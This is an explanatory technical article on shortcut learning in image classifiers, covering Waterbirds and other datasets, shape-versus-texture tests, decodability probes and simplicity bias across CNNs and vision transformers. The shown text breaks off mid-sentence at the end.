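# How architecture, scale and pretraining affect shortcut learning and its correction

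## Spurious cues, network architectures and model correction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "waterbird", to a picture. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in these steps, called weights, until the output matches the labels on a set of example images. Any feature that predicts the label in these images helps the network match it, including features that are not part of what defines the label. Those features are called spurious cues, or shortcuts. The feature that defines the label is called the core feature.

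*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects examples from across machine learning. Classifiers that do well on cows in pasture fail on cows at the beach, because grass predicted "cow" in training. One system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

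People choosing a model want to know whether a network's architecture, size or pretraining affects which cues it relies on, and people repairing one want to know whether these also affect how well a cue's influence can be removed.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a standard test case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They sorted the species into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds, and used backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) and land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious cue because 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

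A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious cue, so Waterbirds has four groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the group sizes in an order that does not match the group names, but the 95% rule shows which size belongs to which group. The last column below shows how a classifier would perform if it used only the background.

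| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95% |

Such a classifier gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right without any information about birds, and gets the other 240 wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

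Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the two move apart. Nothing in this formula refers to groups. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 56 of its 4,795 terms.

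When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, which gives enough rare cases to measure, but the published average weights each group by its share of the training data. Under that weighting, the background-only classifier would still score 95%, so the average alone is uninformative here.

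CelebA, another dataset that recurs in this research, is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses the same photographs with grey hair as the target, so two scores on "CelebA" may refer to different tasks.

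In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive. They found coloured calibration patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces this correlation to a study of moles in children, in which the researchers placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions.

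### How three kinds of network process an image

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The networks below all convert this grid into a list of numbers, called the representation, and end with a linear layer that computes one weighted sum of the representation for each label. The label with the highest sum is the prediction. The networks differ in how they compute the representation.

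In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, with a separate weight for each position, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. This design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A bird in the top left corner involves different weights from the same bird in the bottom right, so training has to cover each position separately.

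An object's position can also serve as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned location rather than shape.

A convolutional network (CNN), such as the 50-layer ResNet-50, processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often three pixels by three. It applies each filter at every position in the image and outputs a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies new filters to those maps. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes how the receptive field, the part of the image that feeds into one value, starts small and grows with each layer but stays centred on the same spot.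 Even before training, the design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones and that a pattern counts as the same pattern wherever it appears. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this design would have blocked the star-and-moon shortcut.

The vision transformer (ViT) comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It processes an image in these steps:

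1. Cut the image into square patches. An image of 384 × 384 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
2. Write out each patch as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and multiply the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch embedding.
3. Add to each embedding a learned vector for its position, and put one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.
4. Pass the sequence through a stack of blocks (12 in the Base model). In each block, a self-attention step updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that depend on their content. A small fully connected network then processes each vector separately.
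5. Feed the final state of the class token to the linear layer.

Vision transformers start with much less of the two-dimensional structure of images built in than convolutional networks do. Self-attention connects every patch with every other from the first block on, and the position vectors initially carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the model has to learn this in training. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* removes even the remaining locality by treating each pixel as its own patch. Because transformers assume less about images, they need more data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained them on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images without strong regularisation, they finished a few percentage points behind ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the ResNets.

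None of these assumptions singles out the bird in a Waterbirds image, so the architecture alone does not determine which cue a trained network will rely on. Convolution makes position hard to exploit, but forest foliage is a repeated local pattern of the kind that filters detect. Self-attention can link two distant patches of sea as easily as a beak and a wing.

### Why a difference between two models need not come from architecture

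Many sets of weights fit the Waterbirds training data equally well. One could classify by the bird; another could classify by the background and memorise 240 exceptions. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system end up with one solution and not another that fits just as well. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of it:

- Architecture, as in the way convolutions make location harder to use.
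- Training data, which may or may not contain the shortcut. More data rarely gets rid of it.
- The loss function. The usual one for classification gives a network little reason to keep learning once it has found a simple predictor.
- Optimisation, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The common methods favour simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

A spurious cue in the training data can affect different architectures in the same way. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports an experiment in which the labels of the training images correlated with their JPEG processing, which is unrelated to what the images show. ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer all became more sensitive to the processing.

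Training also usually happens in two stages. A developer first pretrains a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tunes it by replacing the final layer with one for the task at hand and continuing to train on that task's smaller dataset. A network fine-tuned on Waterbirds has therefore already learned features from a million images or more, and two networks of the same design may have learned very different features.

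Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, on Waterbirds. The models have the same architecture and differ only in their pretraining data and in the augmentation (random alterations of the images) used during pretraining. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% for ViT-B/16 and 44.6% for DeiT-B/16. A comparison between transformers and a CNN could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two models represented transformers.

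Smaller choices also matter. Three teams fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard training, and their worst-group accuracies spanned about 15 points: 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 63% for Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, and 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that training techniques borrowed from transformers also greatly improved a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy, before any change to its design. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that two normalisation techniques alone could significantly alter a ResNet's resistance to adversarial changes in the input. Because one CNN family used these techniques and the standard transformers did not, the paper does not attribute the difference in resistance between the two to architecture.

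Architecture can still matter. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) varied the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation for ResNet-50 and compared the best version with a transformer. The transformer kept a large lead on images unlike the training data. Training differences may explain other gaps between models, and the clean way to test this is to vary one factor at a time. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) holds architecture fixed by comparing 32 ImageNet models that all use ResNet-50 but differ in training. Because such controlled comparisons are still uncommon, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), which disputes the idea of fixed architectural biases, leaves open how much architecture matters relative to training.

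### Representing a cue, using it and removing its influence

A low worst-group accuracy leaves open what happened inside the network, and the prospects for repair depend on that.

A model represents a cue if the cue can be recovered from its internal values, and uses the cue if changing it changes the output. The usual test for representation is decodability, which is measured by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the internal values and checking its accuracy on new images. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the cue. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the cue, and later layers may never use the cue.

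Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one vision transformer fine-tuned to count black shapes on a grid. They used probes to test what the image patches represented. To test whether the model used those patches, they copied the patches' internal values from the run on one image into the run on another (activation patching) and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying the patches changed the predicted count. This is a single model on an artificial task, so the result doesn't show how often the mismatch occurs, but it does show that neither test can replace the other.

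The same distinction applies to core features. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a network whose predictions follow texture may still encode shape. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds and tested it on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. It reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network represented the birds almost as well as it could have, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

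Correction can reduce a model's use of a spurious cue without removing the cue from its representations. Le and colleagues note that a model still contains the spurious information after last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer on group-balanced data.

Editability is how much a given correction reduces a model's reliance on a cue, considered together with the accuracy lost and the data and labels needed. It depends on both the model and the correction, since one correction may work on a network where another fails. For example, when Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into malignant images, the share of cancers their skin-lesion classifier caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. They then painted over the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained. With patches pasted in, the new classifier's detection rate fell from 83.9% to 51.2%, a smaller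 but still dangerous drop. On the full test set, it caught 86.8% of cancers, compared with 90.2% for the original, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The correction also required the location of every patch and a second network to do the painting.

Models with the same worst-group accuracy can differ in how much they can be corrected. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture below, where the digit matched the label in every training example. Worst-group accuracy was 0% whether the lower picture showed clothing or cars and trucks. A new linear classifier on the existing representation could identify the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles.

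## Measuring which cue a model relies on

Worst-group accuracy is the natural first test because it needs no new images, only a label for the cue on each test image. A low score shows that the model fails when the cue and the class label disagree. It doesn't prove that the cue is the reason, since the rare group may be harder in other ways. Blond men in CelebA, for example, may have shorter hair than blond women, which leaves less hair to classify. To rule that out, a tester has to change the cue.

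### Swapping the background

When a cue is in a separate part of the image from the object, as a background is, a tester can cut out the object and paste it onto a different background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom et al., 2020) did this with ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one version of the test set, each object's new background comes from another image of the same class, and in a second version it comes from an image of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

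The same-class version is needed because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by itself. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The background gap is the 6.0-point difference between the last two scores. The other 13.9 points of the 19.9-point drop from the originals to the random swaps come from the editing and the loss of the original scene.

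Xiao and colleagues measured a background gap of 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained only on images from the nine classes, more than twice the gap for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked into whether ImageNet's finer class labels or its larger number of images explained the difference, and found no evidence that either did.

An average gap is also a poor measure of the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a model predict the background's class.

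As a further control, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) removes the scene and places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds. All three are unusual inputs for a network trained on photographs, so a result that holds on all of them is more convincing than a result on one.

Background swaps work only if the cue and the object occupy different pixels. An animal's outline and fur overlap, so researchers needed other methods to compare how much models rely on shape and on texture. Their disagreement over the results shows how much a conclusion can depend on the test.

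### Cue conflict and the shape-bias score

In a cue-conflict test, two cues in the same image point to different labels, and the model's answer shows which one wins. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One result was a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 object images with 48 textures to make 1,280 conflict images in 16 categories, using only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then computed

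$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{correct shape decisions}}{\text{correct shape decisions}+\text{correct texture decisions}}.$$

People scored 95.9%. Of the four CNNs, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Many researchers took this to mean that CNNs are texture-biased by nature.

Early evidence suggested that training strongly affects whether a model relies on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues rendered the ImageNet training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

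Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar shift with ordinary augmentation. They added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, took larger crops (small crops often cut off an object's outline) and trained for longer. The shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also compared a ResNet-50 with a version that used local self-attention in place of convolution, trained with the same settings. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, a 3-point difference compared with the 43-point gain from the training changes.

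*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) applied the test to transformers and reported a higher shape bias for a ViT than for traditional CNNs. Across all errors, however, a ResNet's were more similar to people's than the ViT's were.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias in vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in words. The models scored from 52.9% to 73.8% when they answered questions about the image, but one model scored 38.2% when it wrote a caption. CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions and a common component of these models, scored about 60%.

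### What the ratio hides

Suppose one model correctly identifies the shape in 80 of 1,000 conflict images and the texture in 20. Its shape bias is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%. A second model identifies the shape in 450 images and the texture in another 450, so its shape bias is 450/900 = 50%. The first model looks more shape-based, although the second identified the shape more than five times as often, because the formula leaves out the 900 images in which the first model identified neither cue.

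Real networks can also differ in shape bias while recognising shape about equally often. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with one that had first learned to detect how far an image had been rotated. The label-trained network recognised shape in 13.5% of the conflict images, and the rotation-trained network in 14.2%. The rotation-trained network still had a higher shape bias, 32.3% compared with 21.9%, mainly because it recognised texture in only 29.8% of the images, compared with 48.2% for the other.

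Style transfer can also skew the measurement because it covers the whole image, including the background, with the conflicting texture, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background texture to white. Instead of using a classification task, they compared the model's internal representations to see whether an image was closer to one with the same shape or one with the same texture, so every trial counted towards the result.

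With the full background texture, a supervised ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials. With a white background, it slightly preferred shape, and the vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape quite strongly, which suggested that the networks might only be matching overlapping pixels. However, all the models chose shape more often than chance when Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions.

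*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that the original images are also hard to recognise. People identified the intended shape in 78% of them and the intended texture in only 42%. Restricting answers to the 16 categories hides how poorly the networks do. CNNs averaged 20% on shape and 30% on texture with the restricted labels, but only 4% and 21% when all 1,000 ImageNet labels were available.

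The paper's replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It uses white contours on black for ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and rearranged patches of surface for ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. The score for each cue, called sensitivity, is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the model's ordering of all labels.

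| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, heavy mixed augmentation | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Mixed augmentation blends or masks training images, and adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to cause errors. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within shifting local windows. On these images, the standard ResNet-50 has no preference between shape and texture. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is less sensitive to shape than the standard one, but it has a shape bias of 74% on the original conflict images because it recognizes their textures poorly.

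The paper acknowledges that its contours may miss three-dimensional form, that its textures may retain some impression of shape, and that the benchmark needs more categories. Adding categories without a distinctive shape or texture made the preference scores inconsistent. The validation is also somewhat circular. It checked that the benchmark registered a stronger shape preference after training methods meant to encourage one, which assumes that those methods work.

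*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures shape recognition without a competing texture label. It tests models on generated pairs of pictures that contain the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

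On the anagrams, a ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%. SigLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the supervised ViT's. Adversarial training and training on repainted images both raise shape bias, but they improved anagram scores little or not at all.

Across 86 models, the anagram score correlated at 0.76 with a measure of how much a model relies on the object rather than the background. Shape bias correlated at only 0.32 with the same measure, so it is a poor guide to whether a model will ignore the background in a dataset like Waterbirds.

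### Cue suppression

Cue-conflict tests show which cue a model follows when two cues indicate different classes. In ordinary photographs the cues usually indicate the same class, and a model that follows texture in a conflict may still classify accurately without it. Suppression tests check for this by weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy remains.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* applied this method to twelve networks and twenty people, using 800 photographs from 16 categories. The researchers cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, suppressed texture. The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original images.

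| Model | Type | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | CNN | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | CNN | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 94 | 61 | 91 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | CNN | 95 | 65 | 93 |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 87 | 24 | 89 |
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN | 93 | 42 | 90 |
| MobileNetV3 | CNN | 80 | 22 | 76 |
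| ConvMixer | CNN | 92 | 44 | 82 |
| ViT | Transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| DeiT | Transformer | 94 | 73 | 93 |
| Swin | Transformer | 92 | 71 | 91 |
| CLIP ViT | Transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. The paper concludes that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and that older ones rely mainly on local shape. Modern training brought the same ResNet-50 almost level with the ViT, but it didn't have this effect on every CNN, so design or capacity may still matter.

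The type of image matters as well. ResNet-50s trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

The paper lists several limits. Filtering leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. Some of the pretrained models had also seen augmentations that resemble the suppression, such as Cutout, which masks out squares of the training images. The choice of photographs is also a concern, because most were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. The standard ResNet-50 then scored higher on the unmodified photographs than any other model.

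*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, from July 2026, raises the more basic objection that shuffling an image may remove more of the information that distinguishes a dog from a car than filtering it does. A larger drop in accuracy after shuffling could then reflect that greater loss of information instead of greater reliance on shape.

The paper estimates this damage without using any of the tested networks. It describes each image with handcrafted measurements of patterns at several scales, then uses the undamaged images to find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories. Within that fixed space, $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The Semantic Degradation Index of a suppression method is

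$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before, and higher values mean more damage. The study suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth warping of the image, each at many strengths, and compared the two at similar SDI values.

All five CNNs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) retained less accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure, CNNs rely more on texture. The five transformers (Swin-B, BEiTv2, DeiT3, a ViT trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT) generally retained more accuracy than the CNNs under blur. The two families performed similarly under warping until it became severe, when most of the transformers did better.

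Calibration may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the study also replaced shuffling with warping. Even before matching by SDI, with each method at one fixed setting, four of the five CNNs did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 retained 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Average retention was 68.3% under blur and 72.3% under warping for the CNNs, and 83.6% and 84.2% for the transformers. The study limits its conclusions to the methods, models, dataset and handcrafted measurements it used, and notes that SDI does not guarantee a clean separation of shape from texture.

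### Decodability

Unlike the tests so far, which depend on a model's final answers, linear probes test its representation. Hermann and colleagues froze two texture-biased CNNs and trained probes to identify either the shape or the texture of conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probe identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time, but the network's own answers favoured texture, with a shape bias of 37.5%. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, the probe was correct 66.2% of the time for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, shape became harder to decode in the steps after these.

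A probe can decode a cue that the model doesn't use, so decodability is most useful for deciding how to repair a model after another test has shown that it relies on the wrong cue.

### What a fair comparison of architectures holds fixed

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) notes that comparisons often put CNNs at a disadvantage because transformers usually get more advanced training. It therefore pairs a ViT with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, and matches them on ImageNet accuracy within each type of training. For models trained on images and captions, its authors struggled to find pairs with the same accuracy, data and size. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* avoids comparing CNNs with transformers because its transformers were trained with mixed augmentation and its CNNs were not.

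Someone who wants to attribute a difference to architecture should check the following:

- Both models learned from the same pretraining data with the same objective. The two ViT-B/16 models in the anagram test differed by 54 points.
- Augmentation, training length and other settings match. If they can't, the comparison should include a well-trained version of the older design.
- The models are similar in size and in accuracy on unmodified images. In the 2025 suppression study, the transformers had about 87 million parameters and the ResNet-50s had 26 million.
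- Both models choose from the same set of labels, and neither model's confidence determined which test images to include.
- The results give a separate score for each cue as well as any ratio between them.
- In a suppression test, the methods do comparable damage, and the result holds for more than one method per cue.

Even a comparison that meets all these conditions answers only the question its test poses. The ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training shows how far the answer can move:

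| Test | Result for ResNet-50 | Apparent preference or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original cue conflict | 22% shape bias | Texture |
| Cue conflict on a white background, comparing representations | Slightly above 50% shape | Shape, weakly |
| Each cue shown separately | Sensitivity of 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture | Neither |
| Shuffling and filtering | Retains 28% of accuracy without local shape and 80% without texture | Local shape |
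| Warping and blurring at similar SDI | Retains less accuracy under blur | Texture |

The apparent advantage of transformers depends just as much on which model they are compared with. When local shape was suppressed, the ViT retained 36 percentage points more of its accuracy than the ResNet-50 with standard training, but only 2 points more than the ResNet-50 with modern training.

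## Why trained networks prefer easy cues

When several features predict the label, a trained network usually relies on whichever is easiest to extract, even if the others are equally reliable. Fully connected networks, CNNs and transformers all show this simplicity bias. To study it, researchers need to measure how easy each feature is to extract without referring to which one the network ends up using. Otherwise, "networks prefer easy features" would be true by definition.

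### Simplicity as the number of linear pieces

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define simplicity by the boundary that separates the classes. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. They built artificial inputs from three kinds of coordinate:

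- In a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them.
- In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate along the line in k separate bands. Five bands need four pieces.
- A noisy linear coordinate is a linear one in which some examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1, where the value gives no information about the label. If 10% of examples fall there, the best possible accuracy is 95%, because guessing gets half of them right.

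The main dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which could classify every example on its own. A random rotation then mixed the coordinates, so no single input number corresponded to a feature.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by replacing a feature's value in each test example with one drawn at random from the dataset. The feature kept its usual range but no longer indicated the label. They then measured the network's AUC, which shows how well its scores separate the two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

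Trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (recurrent networks that process an input as a sequence) all used only the simplest feature. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced their AUC to 0.5, while randomising every five-slab coordinate at once left it at 1.0. The networks also used only the simplest feature when it was a five-slab coordinate and the others had seven slabs. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on one linear coordinate when 249 complex ones were available.

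The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs.

Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the simplest feature was a noisy linear coordinate that allowed 95% accuracy, while each seven-slab coordinate allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set, and randomising the noisy coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, more than the noisy coordinate allows, so they must have memorised many of the training examples that this coordinate misclassifies, as the ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training led the models to use the slabs.

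Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The data have one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The proof covers this early stage of training and assumes the output layer's weights are fixed.

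*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to a much broader class of data. The extended theorem requires that one feature separate the classes with a single threshold, that the others need more complex boundaries, and that all features vary independently within each class. If training converges, the final network depends only on the single-threshold feature, however many others there are. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, because theorists lack a comparable description of how deeper networks train. Independence is also a strong assumption for photographs, because a bird's features tend to occur together.

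### Ignored features that can still be decoded

Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images that showed a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. Four CNNs, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, classified these images by the digit alone, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes. However, the digit matched the label in every training image, whereas Waterbirds includes some training images whose background doesn't match the label.

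Kirichenko and colleagues tested what happens when the digit does not always match the label. Their images, called Dominoes, show a digit above a harder picture, which is clothing, a vehicle or a second digit. They trained a ResNet-20, a small CNN, on images in which the bottom picture always matched the label and the top digit matched it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

At 95% and 99%, a linear classifier could identify all three kinds of bottom picture from the network's representation, almost as accurately as a network trained on images without the top digit. It was unreliable only for the vehicles at 100%, where the cue was much simpler than the core feature and had no exceptions.

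Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which they blacked out the top half and checked the network's own answers. This is weaker evidence than the decoding result, because the network could still have been responding to the top half. A black area has few white pixels, which makes it look more like a 1 than a 0.

One ResNet-50 was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images and 94% on images of birds against a plain grey background. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there.

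The two studies are compatible because one used randomisation to test which features a network uses, and the other used decoding to test which features it represents. Exceptions in as few as 1% of training images were enough for the network to represent the core feature. This matters for repairing a model because last-layer retraining depends on the network representing that feature.

### The order in which networks choose cues

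Researchers can count linear pieces for artificial coordinates, but not for colour or shape in a photograph. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) instead gave networks several familiar cues and recorded which one they used. In the training images, all the cues changed together, so any one of them was enough for perfect training accuracy. For example, every image in class 1 might show a small red square and every image in class 2 a larger blue triangle. The test images combined the cues in every possible way. A network that used only colour would score 100% when colour determined the correct answer, but 33.3%, which is chance for three classes, when another cue determined it.

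Scimeca and colleagues compared a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a small vision transformer, each trained from ten random starting points. On images of simple coloured shapes, all three preferred colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used it almost exclusively and scored at chance on the other cues. The ResNet-20 also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks preferred scale instead.

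On photographs of faces, all three networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, so they probably also used a cue that the dataset doesn't label.

The three networks therefore had the same most preferred cue despite their very different architectures, but the strength of the preference varied. This variation isn't clear evidence that architecture affects the strength of the preference, because the transformer was trained with a different optimiser from the other two networks.

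To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity as the size of the smallest network that could learn to label it with less than 1% training error. They varied the network's size by changing the number of channels in a ResNet-20. To measure how stable each solution was, they took a network that relied on one cue, randomly changed its weights, retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed, and checked whether it still relied on the same cue. A cue's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training produces a network that relies on that cue.

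| Cue | Preference order in ResNet-20 | Parameters needed to learn the cue | Basin size, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | More than 273,000 | 4 |

The networks' order of preference among cues exactly matches the order of the cues' complexity. It also matches the order of basin size, except for scale and shape. For the face photographs, the order of basin size matches the order of preference.

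The proposed explanation is that simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. Earlier theoretical work gives an upper limit on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function $f$:

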